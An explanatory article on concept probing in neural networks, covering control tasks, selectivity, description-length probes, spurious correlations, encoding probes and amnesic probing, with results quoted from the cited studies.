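# Concept probing: does a model use the concepts a probe finds, and what can be done with the answer?

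## What a concept probe measures, and the two questions it leaves open

Concept probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries in its internal computations. A researcher picks a concept, meaning a property that people have a name for, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or whether a photograph shows stripes. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a concept probe, to predict the concept from the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. If the probe predicts well on new examples, those numbers contain enough information to recover the concept. Researchers have probed language models, image classifiers, speech recognisers and game-playing programs.

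A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, or representation. It is a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, often a thousand or more. The first list encodes pixels or words, and the last gives the prediction. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions accurate, but nobody specifies what the lists in between represent. Probing is an attempt to find out.

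### Building a probe

Take a network that names the species of a bird in a photograph, one of the cases that de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, examine. A yellow belly helps to tell some species apart, so one might ask whether the network's activations carry that concept. Someone first labels a few hundred photographs, 1 if a yellow belly is visible and 0 if not. These labels are separate from the species names on which the network trained. The researcher then freezes the network, so that its weights no longer change, runs each photograph through it and records the activation h at one chosen layer. That gives a set of pairs, each an activation with its concept label y, and to these the researcher fits

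y = g(Wh + b).

Here W is a table of weights, b is an offset, and g is a fixed function that turns raw scores into probabilities. This is a linear probe, and fitting it changes only W and b. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is more flexible because it adds one or more small layers of its own between h and the answer. The last step is to measure the probe's accuracy on photographs not used in fitting. Repeating the procedure at other layers of the network gives an accuracy for each, and researchers commonly take the layer with the highest accuracy to be the one where the concept is easiest to extract. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that this accuracy depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's data, although papers tend to report it as a fact about the network.

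For a yes-or-no concept, W is a single vector w. The probe outputs "yes" where its score, w·h + b, is positive and "no" where it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where w·h + b = 0. Any two points h₁ and h₂ on that surface satisfy w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0, so w is perpendicular to the surface. The vector w is called the probe direction, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

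Vision researchers call a linear probe's direction a concept activation vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, defined it as the normal (the perpendicular) to a hyperplane that separates the activations of concept examples from those of random counterexamples. To get a vector for "striped", an analyst needs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. The examples alone define the concept, so the results can be surprising. When they ranked pictures of stripes by closeness to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. Kim and colleagues also warned that random images yield a vector too. Their remedy is to refit the vector, typically 500 times against different random sets, and to discard any concept whose measured influence on the network's output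 is inconsistent. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that these vectors can be inconsistent between layers, can mix with the vectors of other concepts, and can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

Probing developed largely separately in language and vision research. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies of word vectors. In 2016, two groups in language research and one in computer vision independently began training linear probes on the intermediate layers of deep networks. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) notes that earlier surveys of concept explanation had covered one field or the other. It reports that vision researchers fit one binary linear classifier per concept and work with its vector, while language researchers fit one classifier over many labels, such as parts of speech, and report how well it does. The underlying mathematics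 is the same. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), early studies in the two fields addressed related questions but often counted as separate lines of research, and the communities have increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability", the study of networks' internal mechanisms.

### What the accuracy has to beat

Belinkov asks whether an invented probe score of 87.8 per cent is high or low, which depends on what it is compared with. If nine in ten photographs show no yellow belly, a rule that always answers "no" scores 90 per cent without using any information from the network. This score is the majority baseline, and balancing the two classes lowers it to 50 per cent. A stricter comparison is with the same probe trained on a network with random weights.

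Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that a probe can score almost as well when a model's contextual layers are untrained. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word in its sentence, for 45 parts of speech. Linear probes scored 97.2 per cent on its first contextual layer and 96.6 on its second. They scored 96.3 when an untrained network, still using ELMo's own word vectors, replaced both layers. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise its tag.

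To measure that capacity, they devised control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Words that share a tag have no grammar in common, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe on the first layer scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe did about as well on the real task, at 97.3, but scored 92.8 on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

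| Part-of-speech tagging (Hewitt and Liang) | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes are 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second but 5.4 points less selective, so the control reverses the layers' ranking. Hewitt and Liang think this is because word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, so probes rely on it more there. They also found that the MLP often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, an error the linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the MLP picked up the plural ending and the name separately and combined them itself, in which case ELMo may not have represented the combination at all. Shrinking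 the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

Selectivity assumes that activations cannot contain the random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which gets labels from a language model by prompting it, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests had ranked it the most selective. Each word's random tag is fixed, so it can be predicted from the word's identity, which activations do carry. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust an accuracy figure, but it does not prove that the probe alone produced that accuracy.

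Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Recent studies shuffle labels in ways that suit their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run, a method called patching. Activations from early positions succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on beat it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, its control probes stay at the baseline of 50 per cent, while the real probes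 score above 99.9 per cent.

### How powerful a probe to allow

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite choice: always use the best-performing probe, however complex. They start from the idea that probing estimates mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

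I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average prediction loss (its cross-entropy) can never fall below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about the label. The bound falls short of the true value by exactly the loss that the probe's own error adds. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so restricting the probe only loosens it. On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a "false dichotomy" when they ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has merely learned the task.

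The argument is sound, but it also implies that comparing layers is pointless if the probe is unlimited. A network computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they cannot hold more information about the parts of speech than the sentence does. If no two sentences share the same activations, which is a mild assumption, the activations hold exactly as much. Every layer is then as informative as the raw text to an unlimited probe. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion and call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction". They also propose a control function, a counterpart to the control task that strips context from the activation and leaves only the word. Against that baseline, BERT, a widely studied language model, yielded higher information estimates about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information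 theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found the two kinds of control almost equivalent in theory and in practice, so the dispute is mainly about how strong the probe should be.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure directly how easily a probe can learn a concept. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe p, sending a label y takes −log₂ p(y | h) bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and right and large when it is confident and wrong. But Bob does not have the probe, so the message length must account for that too. One scheme, the variational code, sends the probe's weights and uses more bits for weights that need high precision. The other, the online code, avoids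 sending the probe by having both sides train it as the labels arrive. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels uncompressed, both sides train a probe on them, and Alice uses it to compress the next batch. Both then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats until every label is sent. A concept that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short message.

On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was modestly higher for real parts of speech (97.5 per cent) than for random tags (91.9), but the variational code was 85 kilobits long for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. At the input layer, where a word's vector doesn't depend on its context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 per cent against 93.7), but their code was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). Across ten probe settings at that layer, ranking by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, and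 ranking by code length gave it in none. When ELMo's first and second layers were compared, changing the random seed was enough to change which one had the higher accuracy.

Mutual information and description length measure different things, and description length is more useful for claims about what a network has made accessible. With either measure, a concept is decodable from a layer, or encoded in it, when a specified kind of probe predicts it from that layer's activations better than a specified baseline does, so any claim that a layer encodes a concept must specify both.

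### How much data a probe needs

Every new concept needs its own labelled examples, and collecting them is the main work of probing. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured how many examples were needed for eight image classifiers on six datasets, with five kinds of probe. For concepts related to the network's task, accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at around 200 examples. With 250, probes reached on average 97.3 per cent of their best accuracy. Concepts unrelated to the task needed more examples and still scored markedly worse. The researchers attribute this to such concepts being less useful for the network to retain. Larger networks were no harder to probe within the range of sizes tested.

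Many researchers avoid training a probe on the images that trained the network because they worry that the network responds differently to images it has already seen. In the two settings where this could be tested, reusing those images made no measurable difference. Wrong labels matter more. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels at random cut accuracy by 9.3 per cent in relative terms. Training on the labels supplied with a popular collection of bird photographs cut it by 13.1 per cent, although only 18.2 per cent of the labels checked were wrong. Nearly all of those errors marked an absent feature as present, and errors in one direction evidently hurt a probe more than random ones. These figures come from image classifiers and may not carry over to language models.

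A probe's output near 50 per cent may mean that the concept is fuzzy or that the probe was trained on too few examples. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by fitting a distribution of possible probes. Its probe gave a 57 per cent probability that an olive is a fruit, close to the share of people who say it is, with high confidence in that figure. For "blicket", an invented word with hardly any examples, it gave 91 per cent with very little confidence.

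### Does the model use the concept?

A careful probing experiment can show that a concept is decodable. People who probe networks usually also want to know whether the network relies on the concept when it predicts. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed it does.

A model uses a concept if changing the concept's value in the activations, and nothing else, would change the model's prediction. Suppose a language model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and must choose between "is" and "are". If editing one layer's activation to encode a singular subject, with every other property intact, would switch the model's choice from "are" to "is", the model uses grammatical number there. This conclusion applies only to that model, task, layer and set of inputs. The same model might not use number to complete "The keys are made of". At a later layer, a probe might still detect number after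 the choice of verb no longer depends on it. A second model with the same accuracy might choose its verbs some other way, for instance by copying the number of the nearest noun.

A probe's accuracy cannot show whether a model uses a concept, because it depends only on the activations h and the concept labels. Any use of the concept would happen in the layers above the probed one, which compute the prediction u(h). If we replaced u with layers that ignore h and always output the same word, every probe would score exactly as before, but the new model would use no concept at all. Even an accuracy of 100 per cent therefore does not establish use. Selectivity and description length have the same limit, because they are also calculated from activations and labels alone. The finding that task-relevant concepts are easier to probe makes use more likely on average, but it does not establish use in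 any particular case, and networks do encode concepts that do not affect their predictions.

A probe's failure doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept, because the network may encode it in a form that this kind of probe misses. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for which word in a sentence depends on which, an MLP probe scored 92.3 per cent and a simpler, bilinear probe scored 89.0. They concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure. To find out whether the network uses a concept, someone has to intervene on the activations and see how the output changes.

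### What can anyone do with the result?

A separate question is whether anyone can act on a probing result. An engineer might want to flag a false statement before a user reads it, correct an answer while the model is producing it, or retrain a medical classifier that turns out to depend on a hospital's watermark. In each case, we can ask what the engineer did differently because of the probe's result, and whether that worked better than what they would have done otherwise. Belinkov hoped in 2021 that probing would suggest ways to improve models but found few successful examples. In one of them, probing and other methods had indicated that the lower layers of language models deal mainly with local patterns in the text. Cao and colleagues therefore rebuilt a question-answering model so that its lower layers process the question and the passage separately and only its higher layers combine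 them, which made the model faster.

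## Why a model can encode a concept it does not use

Two invented networks, small enough to work through by hand, show how a probe can succeed on a concept that the network does not use in its prediction. Both networks classify reviews as positive or negative, and in both the probed concept is the review's tense, coded as +1 for past and −1 for present.

In case A, the activation has two coordinates, h = (t, c), where t is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and c is the tense. The output layer gives "positive" whenever t is above zero, regardless of c. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the tense with 100 per cent accuracy. If we change only the tense of a positive past-tense review, h goes from (1, 1) to (1, −1) and the output is still "positive". Changing the tense doesn't change the output for any review, so the network does not use tense even though a probe can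 decode it.

In case B, the activation is h = t, so it doesn't contain the tense. But suppose tense happens to agree with sentiment in 900 of 1,000 labelled reviews, with 450 of the 500 positive reviews in the past tense and 450 of the 500 negative ones in the present. A probe for tense that reads t is then right 90 per cent of the time, against a majority baseline of 50 per cent. It will score 90 per cent again on new reviews from the same source. On reviews where tense and sentiment are unrelated, it falls to 50 per cent, and on the 100 reviews where they disagree, it is always wrong. Control tasks would not expose this probe, because it hasn't memorised anything.

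Testing the probe on data that breaks the correlation can reveal case B, because the probe then fails, but no data can reveal case A, because the concept is in the activation. A trained network can have both problems at once.

### Training a network on data where the concept cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for case A in trained networks by making a concept useless during training and then probing for it. Their task was natural language inference, in which a network decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this control dataset, so it cannot help a network tell the three answers apart. They built two more control datasets, one in which every subject is singular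 and one in which every direct object is singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

The networks were simple by later standards. One added up the vectors of the words in a sentence, and three were variants of the BiLSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The probe was an MLP with 200 hidden units, trained on a separate, balanced set of sentences in which the property did vary. The words that carried the property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorising them could not improve its test accuracy.

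Across the four networks and three properties, probes scored between 72.4 and 82.8 per cent on networks whose training task did not require the property. These scores were at most 2.7 points lower than those on networks trained on ordinary data. The left half of the table gives the figures for the BiLSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence.

| Probe accuracy, per cent (Ravichander and colleagues) | Pretrained word vectors, property varies | Pretrained word vectors, property fixed | Random word vectors, property varies | Random word vectors, property fixed |
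|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The networks started from GloVe, a set of word vectors trained beforehand on other text, so the probes might have been detecting information already in those vectors. To test this, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on the full MultiNLI data, starting from either GloVe or random vectors. For the averaging BiLSTM, random vectors cut the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, and on subject number from 76.5 to 67.7. Much of what the probe had found was therefore in place before the inference training began. But GloVe was not the whole explanation, because probes still scored above 50 per cent when the team repeated the control experiment with random vectors (the right half of the table). Their accuracy was also still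 almost the same whether or not the property had varied in training.

This design has two limitations. The rules that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the standard probing labels only 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the "past" data. The design also shows only that training gave the network no reason to keep the property, not whether changing the property in the activations would change an answer.

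Ravichander and colleagues used a synthetic task to show that a network can encode information it does not need. The network receives two strings of the letters a and b and decides whether they start with the same letter. In a randomly chosen half of the strings, they inserted a c at a random position after the first letter, so it had no bearing on the answer. The network learned the task perfectly, yet a probe could tell whether a string contained a c with 90.3 per cent accuracy, against a majority baseline of 50.2 per cent. They then trained the network to hide the c from a second classifier, at six different strengths, and at every strength a new probe still detected it with at least 94 per cent accuracy. Smaller networks, with as few as 10 hidden units instead of 600, did the task equally well but encoded the c less clearly, so spare capacity seems to leave room for irrelevant information.

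### Why unused information survives

A network's input contains far more information than the task needs, and ordinary training does not penalise a layer for passing the surplus on. A probe may therefore find information that is only passing through a layer. Assuming that the network uses this information is a mistake that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", as *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but it doesn't follow that the retina recognises objects. Barez and colleagues add that some of the information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and never read again.

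Speech models are a likely example. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can read a speaker's emotion from the activations, even for speakers not in the probe's training data, but that replacing the directions that carry it usually has little effect on the model's answers. The proposed explanation is that the audio-processing layers preserve tone and rhythm in detail, while training rewards only the information needed to produce the right text. Similarly, in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probes could read many task variables from networks that solve Sudoku and mazes, but deleting the probe directions did about as little harm as deleting random ones.

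The later layers may also fail to use information that would help. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to choose a value from about 50 candidates. When it chose the wrong one, a probe on its final layer recovered the right value 73.9 per cent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. During training, a model can also encode a concept before it learns to use it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The last step of these models, the readout, turns an activation into scores for words. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the activations encoded whether a subject was singular or plural earlier in training than the readout expressed it. In a smaller Pythia model, replacing an early readout with the one from the end of training raised accuracy on subject–verb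 agreement from 80.0 to 92.5 per cent, although the gain depended on how the two stages' coordinates lined up.

### When the probe reads something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, reproduced case B in trained networks. One network detected number words in artificial sentences, with sentence length as the concept. Another detected contradictions in MultiNLI, with the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never" as the concept. To keep the concept out of the activations, they trained each network on data in which the concept never varied. They then trained probes on several datasets, each with a different value of κ, the share of examples in which the concept label agrees with the task label.

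When the activations did not contain the concept, the probes scored about 50 per cent, the level of chance, with κ at 0.5, which means no correlation. Their accuracy rose with κ even though the concept was still absent. Case B predicts this, because a probe that reads only the task label is right on a fraction κ of the examples. Correlation also inflated the score when the activations did contain the concept, with accuracy rising from about 94.5 per cent at κ = 0.5 as κ increased.

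Kumar and colleagues used the same training technique as Ravichander and colleagues, but Kumar's probes did not detect the unused concept at κ = 0.5, while Ravichander's detected the unused property better than chance in every setting. The studies used different networks and concepts, and one used linear probes while the other used MLPs. Networks evidently often encode properties they do not use, but they do not have to retain every property of their input.

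Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may use correlated features even when the concept is easy to read directly. Their proof covers probes trained to maximise the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. Consider four activations (t, c), where c alone reveals the concept. The concept is present in (1, 1) and (−1, 3) and absent in (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A probe that uses only c classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights t and c equally does too, but with a margin of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore selects the mixed probe, although using t does not improve accuracy. The mixed probe then misses the concept in a new activation (−1, 0.8), which the probe that uses only c classifies correctly.

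The theorem needs training examples that a linear probe can separate perfectly. This is common because activations often have far more dimensions than a probe has training examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) could perfectly separate the training examples for all 148 visual concepts they tried, with 100 images per concept. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, also tends towards the widest margin on separable examples if it runs for long enough. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that the high dimensionality of activations makes spurious correlations easy to find, and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for other methods to test.

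Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested how well a probe can detect a concept when none of its training images contain it. They trained a probe for "horse", collected 50 horse-free images that it wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe to distinguish those images from other horse-free images. Across 148 concepts, these second probes detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for standard probes and 50 per cent for chance. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. Some of this similarity comes from the method, since the second probe was trained on the first one's mistakes. But the second probes were still only seven points less accurate than the standard ones, so a standard probe's accuracy is weak evidence that it detects the concept rather than its usual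 surroundings.

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, by Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, examines networks trained from the start to output concepts, which, like probes, can confuse concepts that are correlated in the training data. One network still predicted the shape and colour of a bird's bill with high confidence after the researchers had edited the bill out of the photograph. The researchers also generated images of simple 3D shapes and varied how often a torus and an icosphere (a faceted ball) appeared together. With the full training set, accuracy on uncorrelated test images began to fall only when the correlation reached about 0.9. At a correlation of 1, the network scored 99.5 per cent on toruses and 43.1 per cent on icospheres, so it had apparently learned to detect only the torus and treated it as a sign of the icosphere. With less training data, accuracy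 began to fall at lower correlations. A moderate correlation may therefore be harmless if the concept is easy to learn and there are many training examples.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did poorly on negated statements, even after training on the same statements without the negation. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that merely accompanies truth in the training data.

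### Measuring what else moves a probe's score

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) tests probes for this problem by editing a specific attribute suspected of influencing the probe's score. For example, let T be the target concept and N a correlated attribute (the nuisance), each either 0 or 1, and suppose one probe's score is T and another's is T + 0.5N. The second score is at least 1 for every input with the concept and at most 0.5 for every input without it. Both probes therefore rank every input with the concept above every input without it, and both get a perfect score on any measure of ranking accuracy. But only the second probe's score changes when the nuisance changes and the concept doesn't.

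Klein trained many linear probes on two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using data in which target and nuisance agreed 90 per cent of the time. Klein then edited test texts so that only the nuisance changed, for instance by rewriting a restaurant review's remark about food but not its remark about service. In the table, 0 means that such an edit does not change the score on average, and 1 means that it changes the score as much as changing the target would. Each range covers only probes that are statistically as accurate as the best one.

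| Target concept / nuisance (Klein) | Shift in score, Qwen | Shift in score, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service / opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse / gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review / negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative review / first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Two probes for occupation can be equally accurate even though one is more than four times as sensitive to gender as the other. Accuracy did not reliably predict sensitivity to a nuisance concept like gender, since the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

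The last two rows use the same kind of product reviews. In natural reviews, negation is more common in negative ones, while words like "I" and "my" are about equally common in both. But when negation and first-person words were equally correlated with sentiment in the training data, probes became at least as sensitive to the first person as to negation. This suggests that the sensitivity comes mostly from correlations in the probe's own training data. Removing the correlation removed most of the systematic shift, except in the restaurant reviews, where the directions for food and service point partly the same way (a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83) and some sensitivity remained.

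People who cannot rebalance their data can still reduce a probe's sensitivity to the nuisance with little effort, by choosing among probes according to their accuracy on examples where target and nuisance disagree. When Klein did this for occupation in Qwen, sensitivity to gender fell from 0.22 to 0.13 with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding probes that first remove the nuisance direction lowered it to 0.03. The method needs labels for the nuisance, so it cannot protect against one that nobody has thought of. The language models that judged whether the edits were clean agreed with each other only moderately at best. The measure also covers only how the text affects the probe's score, so a probe that passes may still be detecting a concept that the model does not use.

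### Predicting the activations from the concepts

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, propose to deal with correlated concepts by running the probe backwards. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of concepts, using linear regression, and its error is the share of the activations' variance that the concepts leave unexplained:

UV = (squared error of the prediction) / (total variation in the activations) = 1 − R².

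The researchers fit the regression once with all the concepts, then again with one left out. The rise in UV is that concept's contribution beyond the others. In case B, where h = t, sentiment explains the activation completely, so the contribution of tense is zero. Leaving out sentiment raises UV from 0 to 0.36, because tense is an imperfect substitute for it. This comparison prevents the ordinary probe's 90 per cent accuracy on tense from being misread, provided that sentiment is among the concepts included.

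Putting all concepts on one scale also lets us compare them. In the speech model wav2vec2, the encoding probe showed that speech sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity did, even though ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. After Shen and colleagues retrained the model to recognise speakers, its top layers consisted almost entirely of speaker information, yet an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds there well above the baseline. They also tested whether BERT and wav2vec2 encode grammar, which is hard to separate from word identity. Leaving grammatical features out of the regression raised the error even when word vectors were included, so the models encode some grammar that word identity does not explain.

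Shen and colleagues state that the method is still observational. If tense and sentiment were uncorrelated in case A, it would attribute half of the variance in h = (t, c) to tense, although tense has no effect on the output. The results also depend on which concepts are listed and how richly each is described. A linear regression can also miss non-linear relationships.

A concept can be important to a model even if it accounts for a small share of the variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer treats them alike. But in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounts for over 50 per cent of the variance and the complicated one for about 5 per cent. This is partly because the network learns simple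 features first, and training it on the complicated one first narrowed the gap. An analyst who looked only at the strongest patterns in this network would miss the complicated feature, which is half of what the network was trained to report.

### What a failed probe shows

If an activation lacked a concept, later layers could not get the concept from that activation, though they might still get it from elsewhere, such as the activation of a neighbouring word. The harder problem is showing that the concept is absent, because a low probe score can also mean that the probe failed to read a concept that is there.

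Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each 0 or 1, and the concept is whether they differ. The concept is present in (0, 1) and (1, 0) and absent in (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four right. The usual training method sets every weight to zero, and the probe does no better than chance. A later layer with a few non-linear units can still compute the concept exactly and base the prediction on it. The difference is usually smaller in real cases. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Complicated features are also harder to find because there are many ways to encode them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*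 (2024) notes that many different activation patterns can be used to compute whether a sum is odd or even.

A more powerful probe reduces this risk without removing it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that two activations must differ if a probe gives different outputs for them, but may also differ when the outputs are the same, because the probe can discard the difference. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, as the extreme case. Every step depends on information that no simple probe could read. Homomorphic encryption is also too slow for many practical purposes, and they suggest that similar practical pressures push neural networks towards simpler formats.

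*Representation in large language models* argues that the failure of every attempted probe is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is missing. Ravichander and colleagues go further and say that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, since a positive result reveals so little about whether the model uses the information. How informative a negative result is depends on the kinds of probe tried, the number of examples and the layer. Near the output, even a linear probe's failure can be informative. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) used linear probes on activations that feed directly into a linear output layer. These probes might have missed information encoded in a non-linear form, but the study disregards that possibility on the grounds that a linear output layer could not use such information either.

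## Testing use by removing the concept

If a model uses a concept, deleting that concept from its activations should change its predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) built a test on this idea in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained probes to find the directions that carry a concept, removed those directions from the activations, ran the rest of the model on the result, and compared its predictions with the original ones. Researchers could already remove a concept by retraining a network to hide it, as Ravichander and colleagues tried to do with the letter c. But retraining produces a different network, and Elazar and colleagues wanted to explain the original network's behaviour.

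### How amnesic probing works

The test starts with an ordinary linear probe and its direction w. To remove what the probe reads from an activation h, subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h' = h − (h·w / |w|²) w.

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives h'·w = h·w − h·w = 0, so the probe now gives every input the same score. The vectors whose dot product with w is 0 form the null space of w, and the formula projects h onto it. In toy case A, where the output depends only on t, w is (0, 1) and the activation (t, c) becomes (t, 0). The output stays the same, so the test correctly shows that the network does not use tense.

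In a real network, a new probe trained on the edited activations can usually still find the concept. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method first devised for removing bias from models. It trains a probe, projects out the directions the probe uses, and repeats both steps on the result. They stopped when the newest probe scored within one percentage point of the majority baseline. A probe for a concept with many labels has one weight vector per label, so each round can remove many directions. For grammatical relations such as "subject" and "object", which have 41 labels, 18 rounds removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions.

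Removing that many directions would harm a model's predictions whatever they encoded. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, and they counted a concept as used only if removing it did more harm. A second control tested whether the projection had also removed other information. They attached the correct label to each edited activation, as a vector of 32 numbers, and retrained the layers above. If accuracy didn't recover, the projection had removed information that the label could not replace.

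### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues applied the test to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, the model was right 94.1 per cent of the time on the data for the first three properties in the table and 94.0 per cent of the time on the data for the others.

| Property removed (Elazar and colleagues) | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal, % | Word accuracy after removal, % | After removing random directions, % | After giving the labels back, % |
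|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries with about 85 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of about 59, yet removing the phrase-boundary information made word prediction very slightly better. Removing parts of speech or named entities harmed prediction more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with the harm caused by removal (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a concept can be easy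 to read from a layer and still be unnecessary for the prediction made from that layer.

The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence of use, because INLP removed nearly the whole activation and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. Giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8 per cent, so the projection had also removed much other information. The other figures in the last column also need careful reading, because attaching labels and retraining raises accuracy by three to four points even when nothing has been removed. Full recovery would therefore be about 97 or 98 per cent, and fine part of speech falls about five points short.

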